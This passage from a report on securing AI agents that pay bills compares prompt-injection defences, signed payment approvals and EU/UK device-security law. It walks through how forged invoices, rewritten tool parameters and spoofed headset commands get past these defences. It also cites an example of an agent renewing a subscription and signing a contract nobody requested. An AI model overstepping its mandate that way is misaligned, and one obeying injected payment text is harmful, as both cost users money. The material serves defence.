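1. A classifier looks at the structure of the graph without interpreting the text of any email. One version estimates the probability that the action is malicious. It allows the action below 0.33, blocks it from 0.66 upwards, and passes anything in between to the next check.
2. A list contains account numbers, recipients and similar values from earlier legitimate runs. The action goes ahead if its values are on the list and come from trusted sources. (The paper's formula would accept either condition alone, but its worked example requires both.)
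3. A language model compares any action that is still unresolved with the user's request.

On 5,380 recorded runs that Sequeira and Iqbal compiled, this blocked 96.8% of attacks and allowed 96.4% of legitimate runs. Only 3.1% of decisions reached the language model. The paper's headline result for AgentDojo and AgentDyn is similar, with 94.3% blocked and 95.1% allowed, but it comes from rules that the researchers fitted to the same runs on which they tested them. The results on runs that Agent-Sentry had not seen are more informative:

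| Defence | Attacks blocked | Utility without attacks | Time per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | 99.3% | 31.0% | 26.6 seconds |
| Progent (fixed rules for each tool) | 88.4% | 93.7% | 4.3 seconds |
| Agent-Sentry, rule-based classifier | 93.2% | 87.1% | 5.5 seconds |
| Agent-Sentry, trained classifier | 91.2% | 69.1% | 4.3 seconds |

Progent had an advantage here because its rules drew on the whole benchmark. Agent-Sentry did worse when it had learned only from the researchers' own runs, allowing 79.1% of legitimate benchmark runs with the rule-based classifier and 64.4% with the trained one. It would therefore frequently interrupt an agent that often gets new kinds of work.

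In one test, set in a simulated office, the same email address is a legitimate recipient in some tasks and the attacker's target in others. A list will be wrong some of the time whether it includes the address or leaves it out. Agent-Sentry can use its graph to block the message if the address came from outside content and the user never asked to email anyone. Lee's saved account poses the same problem, since Lee could plant a request for a second payment to it and any list would approve the account.

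Sequeira and Iqbal admit two weaknesses that matter for payments. First, the model that drives the agent also reports the sources, so an attack that misleads the model may also falsify the graph. Agent-Sentry checks whether a value appears in the named source, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Second, Agent-Sentry cannot reliably detect a fake invoice that looks genuine except for the account number.

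### AGATE separates approval from origin

A record of where a value came from does not show that anyone approved its use. *AGATE* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) checks origin and approval separately, using fixed rules and no language model.

AGATE bases approval on permissions an operator has set in advance and on approval events reported by the host software. A sentence in a file claiming that the owner has already agreed does not create permission. Each approval applies to one session and to the exact arguments, so it no longer counts if the payee or amount changes. By default, it lasts 30 minutes and covers three uses. A payment approval should cover only one use, although AGATE requests approval again when it recognises a repeated request.

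To track where text came from, AGATE stores digests of 12-character fragments of what the agent reads. It looks for the same fragments in outgoing requests and applies rules about which sources' text may go to which destinations.

One test used a file that falsely claimed the user had permanently authorised refunds. AGATE refused the refund request when the operator had approved no tools in advance. In a similar test involving the permanent deletion of a mailbox, AGATE blocked a request because its content matched an outside source, but the agent then rewrote the parameters and a later request reached the simulated deletion tool. Text matching fails when a request is reworded with the same intention. Requiring host approval for every deletion would have avoided this dependence on wording.

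The same matching also interferes with legitimate work. AGATE issued eight refusals in six of 11 harmless file tasks. Zhang and colleagues attribute five of them to legitimate reuse of content, two to mistaken matches of file names and one to a correct application of the rules. They did not measure how many tasks failed as a result. Legitimate reuse includes copying an account number from an invoice into a bank transfer, which is also what a fraudster wants the agent to do.

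The security results are harder to interpret. Across 12 business scenarios, AGATE issued 28 refusals when the operator's list of approved tools contained 22 tools, 21 refusals when the list was minimal for each scenario, and 19 refusals when it was empty. Zhang and colleagues warn that these numbers count refusals, not prevented attacks. AGATE can connect to OpenClaw, but in the reported OpenClaw measurements it only recorded events without blocking them.

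### One graph for Lee's invoice

Yan and colleagues use an invoice to explain their defence, PROVISO. They argue that the invoice may supply the amount, but the recipient has to come from the user. More generally, an action is acceptable if trusted information from the user and the agent's operator permits the operation and its target, and if that information, together with what the agent reads from outside, supports the remaining details.

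Suppose the wearer says "pay Lee's invoice". The agent finds Lee's account among the saved payees, reads the email and prepares the transfer. The graph then links the transfer to three sources:

| Part of the payment | Source | Who controls the source | Acceptable under the rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request to pay Lee | Spoken command | Wearer | Yes |
| Account ending 4417 | Saved payees | Wearer | Yes |
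| Amount of 900 euros | Email | Lee, or someone posing as Lee | Yes, as a detail |

If the agent tries to pay a different account, ending in 5528, that it found in the email, the graph links the payment's destination to an outsider, and the software should refuse or ask. It should also refuse if the email asks the agent to pay a second bill, because the request itself comes from outside.

If the email gives the amount as 9,000 euros instead of 900, however, the graph looks exactly as it would for the genuine email. A spending limit could stop the payment, as could a wearer who remembers the agreed price. The graph doesn't help with a first payment to Lee either, because a genuine invoice and a forged one would both supply the account number by email. The wearer has to confirm the account number another way, such as by calling Lee on a known phone number.

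*From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of such graphs, distinguishes between a tool's output influencing a decision and justifying it. The graph can show that the 900 euros came from the email, but not that the wearer owes the money. The survey also found few reports of systems that make later changes to the record detectable. Authenticated workflows do this by including in each entry a digest of the previous one.

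PROVISO learns from the outcomes of earlier decisions and compares the proposed action with an alternative, such as refusing, rather than applying its rule directly. On AgentDojo, attackers reached their goal in 0.28% of attempts, and the agent completed 85.41% of its tasks under attack, compared with 83.35% for SecAlign.

That is weak evidence for source labels in particular, because PROVISO received the outside content in this test as part of the recorded runs, without a separate label. It also ran both alternatives in a copy of the simulated environment before choosing. A real bank account has no such copy, so an agent would have to simulate the transfer or limit the choice to paying or refusing. Yan and colleagues did not test attacks adapted to PROVISO.

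### The unverified "user" label

All these designs trust whatever they call the user. Tallam and Miller identify this assumption in CaMeL, and Sequeira and Iqbal state it for Agent-Sentry. PROVISO treats the user's request as trusted information. Zhang and colleagues consider a user who misuses the agent, but not someone who impersonates the user.

Rajagopalan and Rao come closest to checking who the user is. In their system, the user signs in through the company's login, and the software issues temporary keys for that session. The login, like an earlier phone unlock, is weak evidence of who has just spoken through the earbuds. The agent signs the first prompt with its own key, not the wearer's, so the signature protects whatever words the agent received.

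Tallam and Miller propose screening the user's prompt for suspicious links, known attack phrases and unusual wording. This could catch malicious text the user has pasted in by mistake. A forged command such as "Pay Lee's invoice" would pass, because a fake headset can send exactly the words the wearer would use.

None of these papers tests a command falsely labeled "user" because someone has impersonated the earbuds or the host, so the consequences described here are inferred from how the designs work. Suppose a false headset, like the one in ERNW's tests, sends a command with an amount and an account number. The graph would show the request, account and amount as all coming from the user. CaMeL's privileged model would put them into its plan, and an agent with authenticated workflows would sign the payment. Agent-Sentry's rule-based classifier treats it as a sign of legitimacy when every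 sensitive value appears word for word in the user's request. The false command could therefore pass more easily than Lee's real invoice, whose amount comes from an email.

The phone cannot distinguish the earbuds from an impostor with a copy of their key, and it labels a command from either as the user's. Every later check relies on that label, so it may work correctly and still reach the wrong result.

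The label can also be too broad when the right person is using the right device. A wearer who forwards Lee's invoice to the agent supplied the file but didn't write it. Tallam and Miller suggest a separate tag for uploaded files, so their contents cannot trigger a payment without further permission.

A more detailed label would also help with spoken commands. If the host recorded that a command came through the earbuds, a policy could allow such commands to request a payment to a saved payee but not to introduce a new account. Bhattarai and Vu's theory is compatible with such labels, since it requires tags from an authenticated channel, but they treat "user instruction" as a single origin and do not explain how to authenticate the person behind it.

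More detailed labels help only if the host can be trusted. A fake headset cannot change what the phone records about the connection, but someone who controls the phone can write any label and report an approval that never happened. To detect this, the bank would need evidence that the phone's main software cannot produce, such as a signature from a separate device on which the wearer has read the payee and the amount.

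## Signed approvals for payments and other consequential actions

A signed approval is a cryptographic signature, made after the user consents, that covers the exact action approved. It lets the bank check for itself that the wearer approved a payment, rather than trust the phone's report.

### Approval through a second channel

The approval should reach the bank by a different route from the command. Suppose the wearer says "pay Lee's invoice" through the earbuds. The agent prepares the transfer and the phone shows the payee and the amount, which the wearer checks before approving with a fingerprint. A fake headset with a stolen link key could start this process but couldn't supply the fingerprint, so the wearer would only see an unexpected approval request on the phone.

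The second channel helps only if whoever controls the first doesn't also control the second. A code that the bank sends by text message or email gives no protection if the deceived agent can read the wearer's messages, and a code that the bank reads out in a phone call gives none against a false headset, which can answer calls. The phone's screen is independent of the earbuds, but malware that controls the phone could falsify both the command and what the screen shows.

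### What a passkey signs

Many people already carry a suitable signing key. A passkey is a pair of keys for signing in to a website or app. The private key stays in an authenticator, such as a phone or a USB security key, and the site stores the public key. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets web standards, defines the procedure in W3C's *Web Authentication* (2026), or WebAuthn for short. If a bank used it to approve a payment, it would work as follows:

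1. The bank's server sends a new random challenge.
2. The browser records the challenge together with the address of the site that requested the signature.
3. The authenticator looks for a passkey that belongs to this site. A fraudulent site at a similar address cannot use the bank's passkey.
4. The user makes a gesture. It always includes a test of presence, such as a tap. If the bank requires user verification, it also includes a fingerprint, a face scan or a PIN.
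5. The authenticator computes the signature σ = Sign(k, D ‖ H(C)). Here k is the private key, C is the browser's record, H(C) is its digest, and D is the authenticator's own data, which identifies the site and the type of gesture.
6. The bank verifies σ with the public key and checks the challenge, the address and the gesture.

The signature is therefore fresh and meant for this bank. It doesn't cover the payee or the amount, and a login produces the same kind of signature as a payment of 900 euros. Suppose malware on the phone sends the bank a request to pay an account ending in 5528 while the screen shows "Pay Lee 900 euros?". When the wearer touches the sensor, the bank receives a valid signature for its challenge. Like a spoken "yes" to Gemini, the touch isn't tied to the action the user meant to approve.

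W3C's *Secure Payment Confirmation* (2026) gives three reasons for a bank not to put the payment details in the WebAuthn challenge. The challenge exists to prevent replays, each bank would probably have to invent its own format, and WebAuthn doesn't require the browser to display the contents, though regulators may want evidence that the user saw the details.

Secure Payment Confirmation extends WebAuthn to solve this. The browser itself shows the payee and the amount and includes them in the record C, so the signature covers them. A malicious website cannot bypass this display. A shop can also request the signature on the bank's behalf, so a customer who has registered once with the bank can approve purchases at many shops.

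In July 2026 this was still a draft, and W3C required two independent implementations before advancing it. The design also depends on the browser being trustworthy, so someone who controls the phone's operating system could presumably show the wearer one amount and have the authenticator sign another.

### Android Protected Confirmation

Google had already tried to protect approvals on a compromised phone by introducing Android Protected Confirmation with Android 9 in 2018. The feature displays the approval request on a screen that Android cannot alter. According to the Android Open Source Project's *Android Protected Confirmation*, this works even if an attacker has taken over Android or its kernel, because a protected part of the phone runs the dialog.

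Android Developers' *Android Protected Confirmation* describes how an app obtains a signed approval. The app first creates a signing key that works only after the user confirms on a protected screen, and the phone attests to this restriction. For each payment, the bank supplies a fresh random value. The protected screen then shows a short statement, such as "Pay 900 euros to Lee, account ending 4417?". If the user accepts, the phone uses the key to sign the displayed text together with the bank's value.

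The bank then has to check the text as well as the signature. The user confirmed only the text, but the signed message may also contain extra data that never appeared on the screen. If the text names Lee but the extra data contains the account ending in 5528, the signature is still valid. Android Developers' *ConfirmationPrompt* recommends that the bank generate the expected sentence with the same software as the phone and compare it with the signed text.

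Android Open Source Project's *Protected Confirmation implementation* lists conditions that manufacturers have to meet. Android must not be able to simulate the confirming touch or button press, so an agent that operates a phone by generating taps could not approve its own request. The dialog must ignore input for at least the first second, so that a tap meant for another app doesn't approve a payment. No notification may cover the text, and the phone has to cancel the transaction if the text doesn't fit on the screen.

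*Google baraja retirar una protección de Android para las transacciones* (2024), a report by the Spanish news agency Europa Press, describes a trial of this feature with UBS Next and a Swiss university on Pixel 6 and 7 phones. In January 2024, Google's Pixels were still the only phones that supported the feature, and Google was considering withdrawing it.

*Deprecate uses of Android Protected Confirmation*, a note on a change to Android's code, gives two reasons for the deprecation. Each manufacturer had to maintain its own software for the protected screen, which was expensive, and few app developers used it. Google later reversed the change because, according to *Revert "Deprecate uses of Android Protected Confirmation"*, the partial deprecation was inadvertent. OmniROM, which publishes a modified version of Android, has copies of both notes.

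Google's developer reference page, last updated in February 2026, has no deprecation notice, so the feature is still officially available. The page warns that a device may lack the necessary hardware and that the prompt may fail while accessibility services are running, which could exclude people who use a screen reader. A bank that required the feature would probably turn away most of its Android customers.

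| Method | Does the signature cover payee and amount? | Who controls the display? | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passkey (WebAuthn) | No | The website or app | Finished standard |
| Secure Payment Confirmation | Yes | The browser | Draft |
| Android Protected Confirmation | Yes, if the text includes them | A protected part of the phone | Documented, but dependent on rare hardware |

### Google's Agent Payments Protocol

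These methods assume that a person is looking at a screen when the payment takes place. Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 for purchases by agents, including those made while the user is away. The *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* treats every agent as a potential attacker because AP2's designers consider it infeasible to prevent prompt injection.

AP2 uses mandates, which are signed records of what an agent may do. A checkout mandate covers the goods and goes to the merchant. A payment mandate covers the payee, the amount and the payment method, and goes to the companies that handle the money. A closed mandate is for one final purchase, while an open mandate sets limits for a purchase that the agent hasn't found yet.

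AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* requires a "trusted surface" to obtain the user's consent. This is a screen run by ordinary software, with no language model involved. Suppose Lee bills customers through an online shop that supports AP2. If the wearer is present, the payment works like this:

1. The agent asks for the bill, and Lee's shop signs a checkout for 900 euros.
2. The agent drafts both mandates and passes them to the trusted surface.
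3. The trusted surface shows the details. The wearer authenticates, for example with a fingerprint, and the trusted surface signs the mandates. Both contain a digest of the shop's checkout, so nobody can use the payment mandate for another purchase.
4. The agent sends the payment mandate to the credential provider, which is the wallet or other service that holds the wearer's payment details. The provider verifies the mandate and returns a token for this payment. The card network may check the mandate too.
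5. The agent sends the token and the checkout mandate to Lee's shop, which checks that the mandate matches the checkout it signed.
6. The shop's payment processor verifies that the token belongs to this purchase. The shop and the processor then issue signed receipts.

The wearer could also authorize a payment in advance, such as Lee's next bill if it is no more than 900 euros. The trusted surface shows these limits and, with the wearer's consent, signs two open mandates that contain the agent's public key. When the bill arrives, the agent signs the closed mandates with its own key and sends them with the open ones.

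The merchant and the credential provider can then check the signature on the limits, the agent's signature on the purchase, and whether the purchase stays within the limits. If they don't recognise a limit, they have to refuse. They can also send the purchase back for the user to approve directly.

An open mandate can restrict the merchants, the goods, the payees, the means of payment, the dates and the amount of each payment. For repeated purchases it can also set a frequency, a maximum number and a total budget. In one of AP2's examples, an agent buys sneakers for $199 under a mandate that allows up to $200 and expires after an hour.

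AP2 defines the limit for a single payment in cents, but its example of a total budget is "1000.00", which appears to be in dollars. A developer who enters a budget in cents would authorize 100 times too much if the bank's software processes it as dollars.

### What AP2 leaves to trust

The signature on what AP2 calls a "user-signed" mandate may not come from the user's key, because AP2 also allows the company behind the agent to sign after obtaining consent. The bank then relies on the company's claim that the wearer agreed. The trusted surface can be part of the agent's own app if it uses no language model. This arrangement protects against a deceived model but offers little protection if someone has taken over the phone.

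AP2's enforcement of single use is also too weak for open mandates. The agent must not make a second purchase under the same mandate unless the first was rejected, and AP2 suggests enforcing this by having ordinary code guard the agent's key. Payment companies "may" reject overlapping purchases, but AP2 doesn't require them to. Requiring this check would be safer, since AP2 treats the agent as a potential attacker.

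AP2 doesn't yet fit the most ordinary version of Lee's invoice. The initial version supports cards, with real-time bank transfers planned for later. The merchant also has to sign a checkout, which a freelancer who emails a PDF doesn't do. Until freelancers have software that can sign a bill, the payee's identity has to come from another source, such as the wearer's saved payees.

In a dispute, the mandates and receipts together show what the wearer approved and what each company received. But AP2 doesn't determine who bears the loss or how long companies must keep their records (Stuff, August 2026, reprinted from The Conversation). The wearer might therefore have strong evidence of a wrong payment and still not get the 900 euros back.

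### The card networks' schemes

Mastercard developed a similar scheme, Verifiable Intent, with Google. The user also signs either a particular purchase or a set of limits. If the user is absent, the agent also signs the purchase it has chosen. Universal Commerce Protocol Blog's *Agent Payments Protocol* reports that in 2026 both Verifiable Intent and AP2 went to the FIDO Alliance, the industry group that standardised passkeys.

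Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, introduced in October 2025, is meant to help merchants tell approved agents from other automated visitors. The agent signs its requests to the merchant's website, and the merchant verifies the signature with a registered public key. The signature identifies the agent but doesn't show that the cardholder agreed to a particular price. In the wearer's case, a deceived agent could sign its requests correctly and still order the wrong thing, so the bank would need a separate record of the wearer's consent.

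Nishant Kaushik, the FIDO Alliance's chief technology officer, warns that incompatible payment schemes would each define terms and handle security in their own way. A wearer who approves "up to 900 euros" could then be agreeing to a limit per payment under one scheme and a limit per month under another.

### The fields of an approval for 900 euros

For a bank transfer to Lee, the approval could be a signature over one message:

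σ = Sign(k, payee ‖ amount ‖ purpose ‖ expiry ‖ n),

where k is the wearer's approval key and n is a random number that the bank has issued for this payment. Each field prevents a different misuse:

| Field | Value for Lee's invoice | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Payee | Lee, with the full account number | The money goes to the account ending in 5528 |
| Amount | 900.00 euros | The agent pays 9,000 euros |
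| Purpose | Invoice number and a digest of the invoice | The approval pays a different bill from Lee |
| Expiry | Ten minutes after the question | A failed payment goes through weeks later, after the wearer has paid by hand |
| Single use | The number n, which the bank accepts once | Someone resubmits the approval, and another 900 euros leaves the account each time |

The signature has to cover the whole account number, because one in 10,000 random account numbers ends in the same four digits as Lee's, and a fraudster who could open enough accounts might get a match. It also has to cover the currency of the amount, for the same reason that AP2's limits need clear units.

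Single use doesn't prevent two separate approvals for one invoice. If the agent forgets that it has paid and requests approval again the next week, the bank issues a new n and the wearer may approve a second payment. The invoice number would let the bank or the agent notice the duplicate. The digest reveals whether anyone changed the invoice after the wearer approved it.

The expiry time also makes single use easier to enforce, because the bank has to store each used number only until the approval expires. After that, it would refuse the approval anyway. If the connection fails just after a payment, the agent may send the same approval again. The bank should then return the original result instead of paying twice.

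The wearer can't read a digest and can't be expected to notice n. The trusted screen should turn the other fields into a sentence, and the bank should check that the sentence matches the transfer it is about to make. Otherwise the signature covers data that the user never saw, which is a problem Google warns about.

AP2's closed payment mandate has most of these fields. It requires the payee, the amount and a digest of the merchant's checkout, which records the purpose. The digest also identifies the purchase, so a bank could refuse a second payment for it. The expiry time is optional, so a bank that wants one would have to require it.

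### Which actions need a signature

Requiring a fingerprint for every command would make an agent tiresome to use, and people who face constant prompts tend to approve them by habit. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) offers a way to choose which commands should require a fingerprint. It was written for companies, but its ideas also suit a person using an agent through earbuds.

OpenAI distinguishes what an agent can reach from the harm that remains possible once its controls are working. It uses the term "maximum completed effect" for the worst result an agent can produce before someone else has to decide. An agent that can read the wearer's bank statements and draft transfers can reach a lot, but it can't spend money on its own if every transfer needs a signature.

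The guidance recommends explicit boundaries for changes to working systems, movements of sensitive data and significant financial or external actions. Each boundary should have an enforced limit, a required approval and a plan for recovery. For the wearer, that might lead to rules like these:

| Command | Worst result if it is false | Suitable proof |
|---|---|---|
| Skip a song | Brief annoyance | Any paired headset |
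| Read today's email aloud | A stranger hears private information | Recent unlocking of the phone |
| Pay a regular 15-euro subscription | A small loss, usually recoverable | Signed standing limit |
| Pay 900 euros to Lee's saved account | Payment of a bill that the wearer disputes | Signed approval of this payment |
| Pay 900 euros to a new account | Loss of the money to a fraudster | Signed approval, after confirming the account with Lee |
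| Delete all email permanently | Loss of records that nobody can restore | Signed approval and a waiting period |

How much proof an action needs depends on more than the amount. In OpenAI's example, an agent that processes invoices finds that a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it so it can keep working. The vendor and price may both be permitted, but renewing means signing a contract, which nobody asked the agent to do. Checking only the 900-euro limit would miss this, so the approval should state the new commitment.

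Letting an agent read private information deserves more caution than it usually gets, because a disclosure to a stranger can't be reversed. Requiring approval before the agent sends a message doesn't undo an earlier disclosure by another route. Where possible, the agent should have access only to the emails it needs to find Lee's invoice.

OpenAI recommends enforcing limits as close as possible to the system they protect. For a payment, that is the bank. If the agent's software enforced the 900-euro limit, someone who controlled that software could remove it. OpenAI also warns that too much friction leads people to use less controlled tools. A wearer who has to approve every 3-euro coffee might give the agent the card number instead, leaving larger payments unprotected too.

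### Deceived users

A signed approval doesn't protect a wearer who has been tricked into giving it. If a forged invoice contains a new account number and the wearer believes it, the approval will be fresh, specific and correctly signed, and the money will go to the fraudster. The signature could even hurt the wearer in a dispute, because it is strong evidence that they approved paying that exact account.

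Clearer questions reduce such mistakes, but Hossain and colleagues found that some remain. For a new account, calling Lee before signing is more reliable. A waiting period also helps, since the wearer may hear from the real Lee in the meantime.

Signed limits also reduce the damage when someone manipulates the agent into choosing a poor product. AP2 can't correct the choice, but the merchant and the payment companies can refuse anything outside the limits, so the wearer knows in advance the most they can lose.

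### Broad standing mandates

That maximum may still be high. Suppose the wearer tires of approving each payment and signs a mandate for "any invoice up to 1,000 euros" for the next year. A false headset could then send the command "pay the new invoice", and the agent would be authorized to pay it. The signature on the mandate would be genuine even though the wearer knew nothing about the payment.

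If a mandate allows N payments of at most M euros each within a total budget of B euros, the possible loss L is

L ≤ min(B, N × M),

provided that the bank counts the payments. Twelve payments of 1,000 euros put 12,000 euros at risk, while a budget of 1,000 euros reduces that to 1,000. AP2 makes both the budget and the maximum number of payments optional. A mandate for repeated payments on demand that sets neither has no upper limit on the total loss.

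Restricting the payee usually helps more than lowering the maximum amount. If the mandate allows payments only to Lee's saved account, a thief can't collect the money. A false command could still make the agent pay Lee too early or pay a disputed bill, but that is easier to sort out with someone the wearer knows.

The Stuff article describes how an old permission can override a new instruction. A user asks an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it. The agent still has an access token that the user approved weeks earlier and uses it to place the order. The shop sees a valid token but not the instruction. The article proposes attaching signed limits to each task and having the shop check them at checkout. The limits for "find Lee's invoice", for example, would include a ban on paying it.

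### Stolen phones

A phone that holds the approval key is attractive to thieves. Whether a thief can use the key depends largely on which check the bank requires. If the bank only checks that someone is present, anyone holding the phone can approve a payment by tapping the screen. W3C's default setting for user verification, such as a fingerprint or PIN, is "preferred", so a bank that approves payments with passkeys should change it to "required". Even then, a thief who has watched the owner enter the PIN may be able to approve payments, because phones often accept the PIN when the fingerprint fails.

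Passkeys that synchronise between devices let the owner sign from a new phone after losing the old one, but someone who breaks into the synchronising account may also be able to sign from their own device. W3C's payment draft therefore adds a second key that never leaves the device. A bank that receives a passkey signature without one from the usual device key can ask for more proof. This doesn't help if a thief has the phone, because the second key is on it.

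The owner of a stolen phone can ask the bank to cancel its approval key, and the bank's limits restrict what the thief can spend before then. But an agent on another computer may still hold a standing mandate that the owner signed on the phone, and cancelling the key may not stop the agent from using it. OpenAI warns that stopping an agent doesn't revoke access it has already passed to another service. Apps should therefore list all active mandates in one place, as AP2 recommends, so that the owner can cancel them from another device. A mandate valid for only an hour will often expire before the owner notices that the phone is gone.

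## Security rules for connected devices and AI agents

Cancelling a key or a mandate limits the damage from a false command. Product security laws are meant to keep accessories that lack checks off the market. The European Union and the United Kingdom have such laws, and the newest EU law also covers some agents. Standards for agents are voluntary, and several are still drafts.

### The EU rules for radio equipment

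In the EU, wireless earbuds count as radio equipment. Since 1 August 2025, many radio products have had to meet three cybersecurity requirements of the Radio Equipment Directive. According to *Radio Equipment Directive cybersecurity testing for radio products*, a page from the British standards body BSI, a product must not harm the network or misuse its resources, must have safeguards for the user's personal data and privacy, and must support features that protect against fraud.

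The requirements mainly concern products that connect to the internet. According to the *Regulation (EU) 2022/30 factsheet* on the UK government's website, the privacy requirement also applies to wearable equipment, online or not, if it can process personal data. Earbuds with a microphone fit that description. A soundbar is not worn, so the requirement applies to it only if it counts as connected to the internet, which is debatable if it connects only to a computer and a phone.

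Manufacturers can meet the requirements by following EN 18031, a voluntary series of three standards, and can then assess their own products. Those that don't follow it need an outside assessment. The European Commission's *Guidance on the application of the harmonised standards series EN 18031:2024* explains why the Commission accepted the standards only with restrictions. For example, the standards let a manufacturer sell a product that people can use without a password, but a manufacturer that does so can no longer rely on self-assessment.

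Products that handle money face another restriction. For secure updates, the relevant standard accepts digital signatures, secure communication, access control or some other method. The Commission considers none of these sufficient alone to protect financial assets, so these products always need an outside assessment. Earbuds probably avoid this requirement even if the wearer uses them to pay Lee, because the phone makes the transfer.

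Authorities can ban the sale of products that break the rules, as the IoT Security Foundation's *European Union Radio Equipment Directive EU RED Executive Brief* (2025) points out. Each member state sets its own fines.

*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/339* (2026) repeals these rules from 11 December 2027, as broader ones replace them. Authorities can still act after that date over products that reached the market while the rules applied.

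### The Cyber Resilience Act

The replacement is the European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024). It covers most hardware and software sold in the EU that can connect, directly or indirectly, to a device or network. This includes earbuds, soundbars and phones, as well as chips and software sold as components. Medical devices and cars are among the exceptions.

Whether the Act covers an agent depends on how people get it. An agent sold as a phone app is a product, and if it needs the manufacturer's own servers to work, those servers count as part of it. An agent that exists only as a website is generally outside the Act. Open-source software that nobody supplies commercially is also generally outside it, which may exempt a project like OpenClaw. An organisation that supports such software for commercial use still has some lighter duties. An agent with full access to someone's computer could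 therefore be subject to fewer rules than a simpler device such as a pair of earbuds.

The manufacturer has to assess its product's risks and, where they apply, meet requirements that include the following:

- The product must prevent unauthorised access by suitable means, such as authentication, and report possible unauthorised access.
- It must protect data, commands, programs and settings against changes that the user has not authorised.
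- The manufacturer must fix vulnerabilities without delay and distribute security updates securely and, for consumers, free of charge. Where applicable, updates install automatically by default.
- Support must last at least five years, unless people are likely to use the product for less time than that.
- The manufacturer must publish a contact address for reports of vulnerabilities and have a policy for handling them.

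These duties apply from 11 December 2027, but a duty to report attacks already took effect on 11 September 2026, as NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* confirmed that day. A manufacturer that learns that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in its product must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours, more details within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. It must also inform affected users. Similar deadlines apply to severe security incidents, and the duty also covers products that were on the market before the Act.

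The Act imposes this duty only when there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited the vulnerability, so a researcher's demonstration does not trigger it. Manufacturers of Fast Pair earbuds would therefore not have had to report WhisperPair if they knew of no real attacks.

Breaking the main requirements can cost a company up to 15 million euros or 2.5% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Small companies do not face fines for missing the 24-hour deadline.

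The Act requires stricter assessment of "important" products, which include operating systems, smart door locks and general-purpose virtual assistants for the home. Ordinary earbuds and soundbars are not on the list, so their manufacturers can declare compliance themselves. Self-declaration is a weak safeguard unless the authorities also test products, since even Google's outside laboratories missed the flaw behind WhisperPair.

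### The UK regime

The UK's rules, based on the Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act 2022, are much shorter. Since 29 April 2024, they have applied to consumer products that can connect to the internet and to many that can connect only to other devices, including many Bluetooth accessories.

Manufacturers must not give every unit the same default password. They must also publish a way to report security flaws and state how long they will provide security updates, though the law sets no minimum period. The maximum fine is £10 million or 4% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

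The UK rules would have done little about the flaws described so far. They do not require signed updates, and the password rule excludes the PINs that devices use for Bluetooth pairing.

### Pairing checks and signed firmware under these rules

Neither the EU's Radio Equipment Directive nor its Cyber Resilience Act requires earbuds to have a pairing button. However, earbuds that let a stranger record through their microphone are hard to reconcile with the directive's requirement for privacy safeguards. The Cyber Resilience Act applies more clearly, because it requires protection against unauthorised access, and a stranger who pairs without the owner's consent has gained such access. In effect, the act would have required the check missing from the Fast Pair and Airoha products, while letting the manufacturer choose how to implement it.

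The Act also bans manufacturers from releasing products with "known exploitable vulnerabilities". If this rule had applied when ERNW published its warning about Airoha headphones, the brands could not have kept releasing new units with the old firmware.

The requirements most relevant to the Katana soundbar are those on protecting programs and distributing updates securely. A checksum that any attacker can recompute meets neither. But the requirements do not mention signatures, so Creative might have argued that authenticating the Bluetooth connection was enough. Authentication would have stopped a nearby stranger from sending altered firmware over Bluetooth, but perhaps not malware on the owner's computer from sending it over USB.

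The wording also refers to changes "not authorised by the user", rather than by the manufacturer, so a speaker that accepts its owner's firmware after a deliberate physical action could comply.

The Act might have made more difference to what happened after researchers found the flaws:

| What happened | What the Act would require |
|---|---|
| Moorats found no security contact at Creative, and its support system flagged his message as spam | A contact point that is easy to find and does not rely only on automated tools |
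| Skullcandy's app could not install the corrected firmware on the Dime 3 earbuds | A product whose vulnerabilities the manufacturer can fix through updates |
| Sony's reward programme would have barred ERNW from telling Airoha about the flaw | A manufacturer that identifies a flaw in a component must report it to the component's maker |

None of this helps with most accessories people already own. Products that reach the market before 11 December 2027 have to meet the Act's main security requirements only if someone substantially modifies them after that date. Until then, manufacturers can still release earbuds that will never have to meet those requirements, though the reporting duty and the radio rules may apply.

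### Industry objections

Manufacturers mainly object to the cost and the timetable. Heckler and Dose (2026), writing for the Federation of German Industries, argue that products such as digital radios, bike computers and barcode scanners pose no relevant risk. They say manufacturers would still have to pay to prove that these products comply, with no benefit to customers or society. The federation wants to exempt products that are "technically too limited" to cause a cybersecurity risk.

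The Act's preamble answers that insecure products and inconsistent updates already impose costs on users and society, and that attackers can get into other systems even through products considered less critical. The Katana is an example. Creative initially denied that there was any risk, which suggests that manufacturers should not decide for themselves which products are harmless. An exemption seems reasonable for a simple sensor, but not for anything that accepts new firmware over a radio link.

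The complaint about timing is more convincing. As under the radio rules, manufacturers can show compliance more easily by following an officially recognised standard. But cyberresilienceact.eu (2026), an independent guide, reported on 30 July that no standard for the Act had yet been recognised. The European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act implementation* lists a further set of standards for 30 October 2027, six weeks before the Act applies in full. Without them, manufacturers of important products need an outside assessment, and Heckler and Dose expect a bottleneck. They want at least 36 months between publication of the standards and the deadline. DIGITALEUROPE's *Digital simplification package Cyber* (2025) had already proposed that the Act apply only once standards were available.

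The Commission has kept the date. In July 2026 it issued non-binding guidance, aimed particularly at small companies, with 67 practical examples (European Commission, *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation*). The guidance should help companies interpret the Act, but it cannot replace the missing standards. Manufacturers of ordinary earbuds are less affected, because they can assess their own products with or without the standards.

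Heckler and Dose also object that the duty to report attacks never ends, and suggest limiting it to five or ten years after support for a product expires. For headphones, a late report could still be useful, because phones may still accept their old link keys. The federation has a stronger point about the 24-hour deadline, which starts when a manufacturer "becomes aware" of an attack. The Act does not define how certain the manufacturer has to be.

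### Standards for agent identity

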